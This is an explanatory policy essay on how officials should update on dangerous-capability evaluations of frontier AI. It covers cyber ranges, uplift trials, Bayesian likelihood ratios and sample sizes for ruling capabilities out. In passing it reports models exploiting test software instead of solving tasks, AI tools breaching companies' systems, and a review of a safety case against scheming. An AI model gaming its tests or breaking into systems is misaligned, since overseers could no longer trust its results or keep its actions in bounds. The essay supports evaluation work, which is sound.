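# How policymakers should update on dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models

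## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and who acts on them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. Evaluators are mostly concerned with attacks using biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in ways people cannot control. Developers run these tests on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), usually before release. Government institutes and independent groups run them too.

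When policymakers receive a report on a new model, they have to decide whether to press the developer for stronger protections, warn companies, propose a law, or leave things as they are. The report contains some scores, a description of the tests and a few caveats, and the scores alone are rarely enough to make that decision.

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute had built. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, the models ran with their cyber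 safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. How much a minister should update on the danger to real companies depends on what kind of test this was and how the simulated network differs from a real one.

### The kinds of test

The cheapest tests are sets of questions. A common one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which covers knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that might interest a malicious actor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists it alongside LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, in its survey of practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Software can grade multiple-choice answers directly. For open-ended answers, evaluators often have a second language model grade them using an expert-written marking scheme, and check its marks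 against those of human experts. These tests are fast and cover a wide range of topics. But they bear little resemblance to how anyone would use a model to cause harm, so the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

In an agent task, the model has to carry out actions rather than just answer questions. Evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, software that supplies tools, a prompting procedure and a way of recovering from errors, and let it work through many steps. The standard example in computer security is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a "flag" that evaluators have hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is automatic, and a challenge can require anything from a single trick to a long chain of them.

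A cyber range is a bigger version of the same idea, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. Ranges differ a great deal, so a report that a model completed one means little until the reader knows which range it was. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Another range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so the two models that solved it found routes of attack that its builders had not put there.

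In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for days or weeks. They may check how much the model helps with each step of a fixed scenario, such as a particular crime. Or they may give it a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. The work is expensive, so it covers fewer areas than automated testing, and the AI Security Institute notes that evaluators usually try each scenario only once. The result is closer to an informed expert opinion than to a measurement, but that is not a reason to ignore it.

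Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use, such as internet search. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, novices attempt a safe simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without, and evaluators compare the two groups' success rates. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of all these methods, trials most directly address what policymakers need to know. But they are slow, and they are hard to design because the task must be harmless yet still provide evidence about harm.

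Evaluators have not settled on how to run these tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST that was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST's draft on human uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is dated 24 November 2026 and is open for comment until February.

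Time limits what a report can contain. In an early account of its methods, the AI Security Institute described a staged procedure, which it called a work in progress. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and write-up. If the results suggest a relevant jump over earlier models, the evaluators spend another week or two on manual work and some red-teaming. Full red-teaming, perhaps with a human trial, follows only if the findings remain worrying, and can take several more weeks. The absence of a human trial from a report may therefore mean that earlier tests found too little to prompt one, or that the release date came first. The institute also left open how well the quicker tests predict the results of the slower ones.

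### Score, capability and risk

Reports on these tests often fail to distinguish between score, capability and risk. The score is what happened in the test, which here is that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The capability is the general ability that the score is meant to indicate, in this case breaking into a moderately well-defended company network without human help. The risk is how likely that capability is to lead to harm in the world, and how bad the harm would be.

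A score can overstate a capability if the model has a head start, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, or if evaluators tune the model's set-up on the same tasks they later use for the test. Careful evaluators keep the two sets of tasks apart. A score can also understate a capability if evaluators don't do enough elicitation, the effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. They try different prompts, give the model tools, train it further on the subject, or get round the safeguards that make it refuse. In its early account, the AI Security Institute said it still had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor might. It had also found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of computer security, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the others.

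Getting from capability to risk takes a threat model, which is a stated path from an actor with a model to a specific harm, step by step. For Zero Energy it might run like this:

- a criminal group gets access to the model, or to one as good
- the group defeats or avoids the safeguards
- it picks a company whose network resembles the simulated one
- the model gets in before the company's defenders notice
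- the group uses that access to do serious damage

The test covers only part of the fourth step, since Zero Energy had no defenders to notice anything. The rest depends on facts about criminals, companies and the developer's protections, which testing the model cannot reveal. The AI Security Institute has said more generally that evaluators cannot turn test results into assessments of risk without detailed and rigorous modelling of the paths to harm.

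Developers have several ways to judge from test results whether a model is safe to release, and each rests on a different assumption. The simplest is to compare the model with an older one already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the developer infers that it is acceptable too. This works only if the earlier judgement was right and the tests can still tell models apart. A developer can also look for bottlenecks. Experts might say that novices fail at biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, and the evaluators then test whether the model can supply that help. If it can't, the developer infers that the bottleneck still offers protection. This inference depends on the experts having picked the right obstacle. Simulating a large part of the attack from end to end avoids that assumption, but costs far more. The Frontier Model Forum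 presents these as methods a developer can try in turn, using the more demanding ones for models that the easier ones cannot clear.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described by a developer or government, that triggers stronger safeguards or other action. In the version of OpenAI's policy that METR compiled in December 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. No test directly shows whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a company's staff weigh several scores and make a judgement, and readers can ask to see their reasoning. Where thresholds should be set is much disputed.

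### How the practice began, 2023–2024

The practice is only a few years old. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues at other organizations, proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to guide training and release. The same year, METR introduced the idea of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September. The British institute began building its testing team that November and reported results on four large language models in roughly its first year. In March 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Mary Phuong published one of the first broad sets of tests, which covered persuasion, computer security and a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources. Two months later,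 at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

### Who runs the tests and who sees the results

Developers still produce most of the results and are the first to act on them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. METR compared these and found that nine set capability thresholds, nine include conditions for holding back a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only seven include an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities when testing it, so a reassuring result from one of the other five companies may understate what its model can do.

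In Britain the main public evaluator is the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its job is to inform government, and it tests models before and after release. In its early account, the institute judged the science too immature for outside tests to certify a model as safe. It built its newer cyber ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the agency that advises British organisations on computer security. Because of that link, a test result can quickly lead to a public warning. A day after the institute published its Zero Energy findings, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* the centre's message that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

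The American counterpart is in a weaker position. Part of the Commerce Department, it was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could soften findings, while others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

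Much of the American testing of AI models' cyber capabilities now happens in secret. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA, among others, to build a classified process for measuring these capabilities. The same agencies set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider able to catch a mistake.

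The scheme is voluntary, and outsiders know little about it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that officials finalised the tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own AI tools had breached other companies' systems, and that a White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are decent reasons to keep the details of hacking tests secret, but state legislators, and members of Congress without the right clearance, don't see the results and have to rely on what the developers and the British publish.

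Independent evaluators such as METR could fill part of that gap, but they usually depend on developers for access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests run by companies or by outside testers the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong, given what the British institute does, but a government tester probably still needs the developer's cooperation to examine a model with its safeguards off, as in the Zero Energy test. A company's own test can be accurate, but it is still worth asking who chose the tests and whether the company could have withheld a bad result.

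Legislators have begun to write these tests into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In the European Union, developers who sign the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Both texts, which METR reproduces beside the company policies, leave much of the choice of thresholds to the developer.

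## How far one result should move a belief

A minister who reads that a model has passed a dangerous-capability evaluation already has some opinion about how dangerous the model is, perhaps from earlier models or from advisers. The result should shift that opinion, and Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the size of the shift:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way to write a probability. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, it has a 90% chance of not being dangerous, so the odds of danger are 1 to 9. The old odds, which statisticians call the prior, are what the minister believed before seeing the result, and the new odds are what the minister should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is not. When the ratio is 1, the result was equally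 likely either way and the minister has learned nothing from it. A ratio above 1 is evidence of danger, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

Political scientists use the same rule to weigh explanations of historical events. In one worked example, *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) gives an ordinary piece of supporting evidence a ratio of 5 and a "smoking gun" memo a ratio of 50. Someone who started at 10% would move to about 36% on the ordinary evidence alone, or to about 85% on the memo alone.

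Here, "dangerous" means only that the model really has the capability in question, such as being able to coach a novice through making a virus, whether or not anybody is likely to use it for harm.

### An easy test and a hard test

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose officials think a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and they can choose between two tests. The easy test is a set of knowledge questions, which dangerous models pass 95% of the time and harmless models pass 50% of the time. The hard test requires the model to complete a safe version of the whole task, which dangerous models do 50% of the time and harmless models do 2% of the time.

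| Result | Probability if dangerous | Probability if harmless | Likelihood ratio | Belief moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the easy test | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | about 17% |
| Fails the easy test | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | about 1% |
| Passes the hard test | 50% | 2% | 25 | about 74% |
| Fails the hard test | 50% | 98% | 0.51 | about 5% |

Counting models gives the same answers. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. The easy test is passed by 95 dangerous models and 450 harmless ones, so only about 17% of the models that pass are dangerous. Five dangerous models and 450 harmless ones fail it. The hard test is passed by 50 dangerous models and only 18 harmless ones. But the other 50 dangerous models fail it, so failing the hard test is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless than failing the easy one.

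Failing an easy test is therefore good evidence that a model is safe, and passing a hard, realistic test is good evidence that it is dangerous. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) described a "weird one-directionality" in the tests of the time: a model that failed was probably safe, but one that passed might or might not be dangerous. The essay warned that companies might keep raising the difficulty one step at a time, and that a dangerous model might arrive before anyone had a test strong enough to justify costly action.

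If officials start with a 10% estimate that a model is dangerous, a pass on the hard test should raise it to 74%. Concluding 98% because only 2% of harmless models pass is an easy mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. It ignores the starting odds, which were nine to one that the model was harmless. Had the officials started at 1%, the same pass would have raised their estimate only to about 20%.

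A saturated test is the extreme case of an easy one. If 99% of dangerous models and 97% of harmless ones pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 10.2%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of sixty widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation. A test can also fail to distinguish between models when scores are well below 100%. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory experiments. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that on the standard version, where the model has to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Anyone who saw only the multiple-choice scores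 would have thought o3 no better at virology than o1.

For several years labs implicitly relied on low scores to justify safety, according to METR's Lawrence Chan in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. That argument fails once models pass the tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections because improving scores meant it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which examined eight labs' tests, quotes the company calling the step "precautionary and provisional". In the example's terms, Anthropic no longer had the failure that would have lowered the probability to 1%, but it also didn't have the pass on the hard test that would have raised it to 74%.

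The same gap remained a year later. In April 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models exceeded every human expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but their strong results on agent tasks were "less conclusive".

### What makes a positive result strong

A high pass rate is uninformative by itself. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the value of a test depends on how differently dangerous and harmless models score on it. A method that gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones cannot distinguish between them.

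For a positive result, the pass rate of harmless models usually matters more than that of dangerous ones. If dangerous models passed the hard test 80% of the time instead of 50%, a pass would raise officials' belief that a model is dangerous to 82% instead of 74%. If harmless models passed it 10% of the time instead of 2%, a pass would raise that belief only to 36%. So most ways of strengthening a positive result work by stopping harmless models from passing.

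Passing a realistic test is stronger evidence that a model is dangerous. A model can know a great deal of virology and still be no use to a beginner whose experiment has gone wrong, and a written test won't detect the difference. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a much more demanding hypothetical trial, in which non-experts with $50,000 each would have perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor. They would have to buy the equipment and learn the laboratory skills themselves. Simplifying the test environment makes a pass weaker evidence. The simulated network Zero Energy had no defenders, so a model that a competent security team would catch could also have passed. But dangerous models also fail demanding tests more often, perhaps because a tool breaks or time runs out, which makes these tests worse at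 ruling danger out.

A human baseline, the score that people get on the same test, helps evaluators decide what counts as a pass. Fewer harmless models will match working experts than will reach a low round number. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one test, the comparison favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version.

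People and models should also have comparable resources. In 2026 an outside *Review of the CB risk determination* examined Anthropic's chemical and biological tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 and estimated that the human participants in one task had two to ten times the model's resources. Because of the model's disadvantage, it would be more worrying if it beat them, but less reassuring if it didn't.

Success criteria matter because evaluators can otherwise find a pass after the fact. Suppose they run ten tests like the hard one and report only the passes. If the tests are independent, a harmless model has about an 18% chance of passing at least one, and a dangerous model is almost certain to. The likelihood ratio drops from 25 to about 5.5, so the officials should put the probability that the model is dangerous at 38% instead of 74%. Fixing the criteria in advance, including which test counts,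 keeps a harmless model's chance of passing at 2%. It also protects the pass rate for dangerous models, which would fall if a developer that would rather not find danger raised the pass mark after seeing the scores.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting these tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), calls for developers to state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In its hypothetical example, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score is only minor evidence that it has them, and means further testing is needed. Reed and colleagues checked three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 against this standard, and none stated concretely what would have shown its conclusions to be wrong. Choosing a threshold is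 also hard. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* notes that OpenAI once treated an expert grade of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern, and that the company's researchers called the number fairly arbitrary.

A positive result is also weaker evidence if the model saw the task in training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task conclusively shows that a model can do at least that much, but "conclusively" is too strong in this case. *The limits of black box evaluations* describes a hypothetical look-up table that holds the right answer to every question on a test. It would get full marks but could do nothing else. Real contamination, where test questions or answers get into the training data, is usually less complete, but it still helps harmless models pass. Keeping the tasks private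 makes this less likely.

However, secrecy makes it harder for readers to judge whether a test is realistic. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 printed none of the 33 questions in its private set about biological weapons, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for reasoning or just recall. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example with dangerous details removed, which seems worth the small loss of secrecy.

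Even small grading errors can make a pass much weaker evidence of danger. Suppose the grader on the hard test wrongly accepts one failed attempt in ten. The pass rate rises from 50% to 55% for dangerous models, but from 2% to about 12% for harmless ones. After a pass, officials should then put the probability that the model is dangerous at 34%, less than half of what they would have believed if they had trusted the grader. This is why McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state how well human graders agreed and whether anyone checked an automated grader against them. Models can also pass without doing the task. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a METR report of frontier models that instead exploited the test software or the test cases they could see. In a hacking test, that might itself be worrying, but it is poor evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure.

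When someone else replicates a result, it is less likely that a fault in the set-up made a harmless model look dangerous. For a harmful output that evaluators have reproduced, Kaur puts the likelihood ratio at 1 divided by the probability of a false positive. A 5% chance of a false positive gives a ratio of 20, and a 1% chance gives 100. The repeat must use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first run. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial. A second team that uses the first team's tasks and grader may repeat its mistake, which is one reason several tests can be weaker evidence than their number suggests.

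Outside checks are still patchy. The *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't replace the rare expertise needed for a new chemical or biological weapon. But it found that this conclusion relied heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. It also found that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of this part of its assessment.

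### Where the probabilities come from

The pass rates in the example were assumed. Evaluators have to estimate theirs, and nobody has a hundred dangerous models to test. Kaur recommends running the test on a reference model known to have the capability and counting how often the test detects it. Kaur writes that labs routinely build such models, but almost none publish the detection rate.

The rate at which harmless models pass is harder to estimate. Older models that everyone agrees are harmless are probably too weak to be a fair comparison. A new model that falls just short of the capability will pass more often than an old one that is nowhere near it, so using older models makes a positive result look like stronger evidence than it is. As a fallback, Kaur suggests using an upper limit. If evaluators can show only that harmless models pass less than 5% of the time, they should use 5% in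 the calculation.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers asked whether each body of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the likelihood ratio in words. They published no figures because they thought the estimates were "highly subjective", the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing.

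They instead graded the evidence verbally, as moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's own tasks and weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. The two reviewers who did this work found that it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, though the grades themselves were not directly useful.

Their objection is a good one, because a reader who sees "74%" can easily forget that somebody guessed the 2% behind it. But verbal grades can be just as misleading. The political scientists' smoking gun had a ratio of 50 in one example, while a smoking gun of 30 decibels, on a scale that *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* also discusses, has a ratio of 1,000. The first would raise a probability of 10% to 85%, and the second would raise it to 99%.

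A range is probably the best compromise. If experts agree only that harmless models pass the hard test between 1% and 10% of the time, a pass raises officials' estimate from 10% to somewhere between 36% and 85%. Even the low end is well above 10%, and the width of the range shows that the pass rate for harmless models is the number most worth measuring better.

Experts can also estimate directly how much a result would change their minds, without using pass rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual risk of a large epidemic caused by people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. These estimates imply a likelihood ratio of about 5 for such an epidemic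 occurring, not just for AI having a capability.

Such answers aren't always consistent. The median was only 1.25% for a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, although that should be a much more direct sign of danger than a test score. Most participants also underestimated how soon AI would match the virologists on the test. They expected it only after 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025.

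### When experts start from different beliefs

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a framework in which a forensic expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds. Applied to AI, evaluators would report how strongly a result indicates danger, and ministers would combine that with their own prior beliefs. Ministers who started with different beliefs could still agree on how much the result should change them.

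They may remain far apart, though. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and forecasters before the results of a laboratory trial of AI help for novices came out. They asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

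After the trial found no significant benefit from AI, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median rose to 0.7%, which implies a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. A result of that strength cannot bring together people whose estimates start 200-fold apart. Estimates were notably closer in the second survey, but by then respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results.

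Officials will often find it more useful to ask whether a disagreement about starting beliefs affects the decision. They can work backwards with Bayes' rule to find which starting beliefs would make a result decisive. Suppose a government would act if it thought a model more likely dangerous than not. It would act after a pass on the hard test if its starting belief was above about 4%, but after a pass on the easy test only if it was above about 34%. Two ministers who started at 5% and 30% would therefore make the same decision in either case, acting after a pass on the hard test but not after a pass on the easy one.

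For catastrophic harms, 50% is too high a bar. Kaur sets the bar by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, release makes sense only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. In the example, even a failure on the easy test would not quite clear the model, because it leaves odds of 1 to 90. How to weigh those harms is a political choice that no test result can settle.

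Other disagreements come from unstated assumptions. In an earlier paper, Barnett and Thiergart argued that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that assessors ask which assumptions rule out other readings of a measurement. A pass on the hard test could instead mean that the model had already seen the tasks, that the grader was too generous, or that the test left out an obstacle that matters in real life. If a developer explains why it rejects each of these readings, a critic who distrusts the grader can redo the calculation with a 10% error rate and see how much the result changes.

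A written assumption can still be false, and the same paper warns against treating a completed checklist as proof. It recommends independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are disputed, or an institution's incentives make its own review hard to trust. It also acknowledges that officials can sometimes be justified in acting before they have narrowed the explanations to one.

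## What a model's failure on a test can show

In the worked example, failing the easy test cut the probability that a model was dangerous from 10% to about 1%, assuming that dangerous models fail that test only 5% of the time. In practice, a dangerous model might also fail because the evaluators ran too few attempts, gave it too little computing power, or left its safeguards on. Failure in some runs in one set-up therefore doesn't show that the model would fail in every run anyone might try, including runs by people with more time and better tools than the evaluators had.

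Some researchers doubt that tests can support the second claim. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful capability. Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that tests of a model's behaviour cannot set an upper limit on what it can do, however thorough they are. A failure can still be good evidence without being proof. How good it is depends mostly on details that a report can disclose and a reader can check.

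### How many failures are enough

Suppose a model tries a dangerous task ten times and fails every time. Its true success rate might be zero. But a model that succeeds one time in ten would also fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so the result doesn't rule that out. The usual approach is to find the success rate at which a run of failures this long would happen only 5% of the time, and to treat that as the upper limit. For *n* straight failures:

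upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Straight failures | Highest success rate still allowed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

The last three rows come from *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems. For long runs, dividing 3 by the number of failures gives nearly the same answer.

A model that fails all ten runs of a test could still have a success rate as high as 26% (the 95% confidence limit), and even a much lower rate can be dangerous if a malicious user can keep trying. A ten-run test would miss a 5% success rate about 60% of the time, but someone who made twenty attempts with the same model would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts matter a lot in hacking, where another try may cost a few dollars, and less where each one takes weeks in a laboratory.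 The success rate that evaluators need to rule out therefore depends on the threat model, which readers have to guess if the report doesn't state it.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) sets out a formal test for deciding whether a model's success rate on a dangerous task is acceptably low. Evaluators first choose a safety threshold, the highest success rate they are willing to accept. They then assume that the model's true rate is at or above the threshold, and reject that assumption only if they see too few successes for it to be believable. The test is one-sided because it checks only whether the rate is low enough. With a threshold of 1%, 299 straight failures are enough to conclude that the rate is below the threshold. If the model succeeds once, the evaluators need 473 trials in total.

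A test can also fail to clear a harmless model by chance. If the model's true success rate is one in a thousand, well under the threshold, it still has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials. Statisticians call the chance of correctly clearing a model the test's power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive it for different numbers of trials, so evaluators can work out in advance whether a test is big enough to be worth running.

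Evaluators can also save effort with a sequential test, in which they update a likelihood ratio after each trial and stop once it crosses a limit they set beforehand. When the model lacks the capability, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-length test that allows for a few successes. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence still takes at least 299 trials, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has slightly more than a 5% chance of failing 298 times in a row. Evaluators who have no stopping rule, but look at the results as they come in and stop when they like them, lose the guaranteed limit on error rates.

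Testing for many capabilities also raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. Suppose a developer tests for ten capabilities, with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing each. If the model were right at the threshold on all ten and the tests were independent, the developer would have a 40% chance of clearing at least one by mistake. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the 5% by the number of capabilities, so the model must fail 528 straight times to be cleared on each one, instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version of the Simes correction, which is usually less demanding.

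In a reanalysis of published data, several widely cited evaluations that had reported a capability absent turned out to be underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. The evaluators had run too few trials to know whether the models were dangerous.

All of these numbers depend on the trials being independent and resembling real use, and *R-BED* lists both as assumptions. If a model fails because it lacks some tool, it will fail for the same reason every time, and 299 runs provide little more evidence than one. Spreading the runs over many tasks helps, but an average can hide differences between tasks. A model might fail at almost every kind of attack but succeed reliably at one, and an attacker would use that one.

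For rare harms, adding more trials soon stops being practical. Kaur considers a model that gives no harmful answers to a benchmark of 520 harmful requests. As evidence for a true harmful-answer rate of 1% rather than 0.5%, this result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, so officials who had put a 10% probability on the higher rate should drop to under 1%. For a rate of 0.1% rather than 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and they should only drop to about 8%. If the higher rate is below about 14 in a million and the alternative is half that, even 100,000 answers with none harmful would not halve the odds of the higher rate.

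A better testing method can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of harmless ones. If one such campaign gets no harmful output, that is as much evidence that the model is harmless as about 4,400 clean answers would be at a rate of one in a thousand. So for the worst harms, it is probably more useful to ask how hard the evaluators tried than how many prompts they used.

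### How hard the evaluators tried

For misuse, as Barnett and Thiergart put it, evaluators need to be better than potential attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They don't need to find everything a model could do. Staying ahead of amateurs may be realistic, since evaluators can use versions of the model without safety training and can train it further, but staying ahead of a government with its own specialists is much less so.

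The clearest recent evidence on elicitation concerns how much computing a model is allowed to use. Models read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and evaluators usually cap the number a model can use on each attempt. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular raised those caps well above normal levels. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports this result, warns that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. Runs at the higher cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which would not deter many criminals. The cost is more of a problem for evaluators, who have to pay for several runs of each of many tasks.

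Low token limits hide the most worrying abilities first, because long tasks take more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes at a given success rate. For the most capable models, the horizon on hacking tasks at 80% success was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The Last Ones, the easier of the company networks described earlier, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a minister should barely update on a report that a model failed to complete it with 10 million.

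How much extra computing improves a model's score depends on the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Ten times the usual computing budget raised scores on very hard mathematics problems by about 12 percentage points. Nearly doubling an already large budget on a software engineering benchmark added only 0.3 points, and a budget hundreds of times the usual size added about the same on a set of difficult medical questions. But on AISI's hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

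A low score on a hacking test with a small budget is therefore weak evidence that the model can't hack, while a low score on written medical questions may be close to the best the model can do. It seems plausible that tests of biological knowledge behave like the medical ones, but nobody has shown this. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually got more out of large budgets, so a budget that was adequate for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

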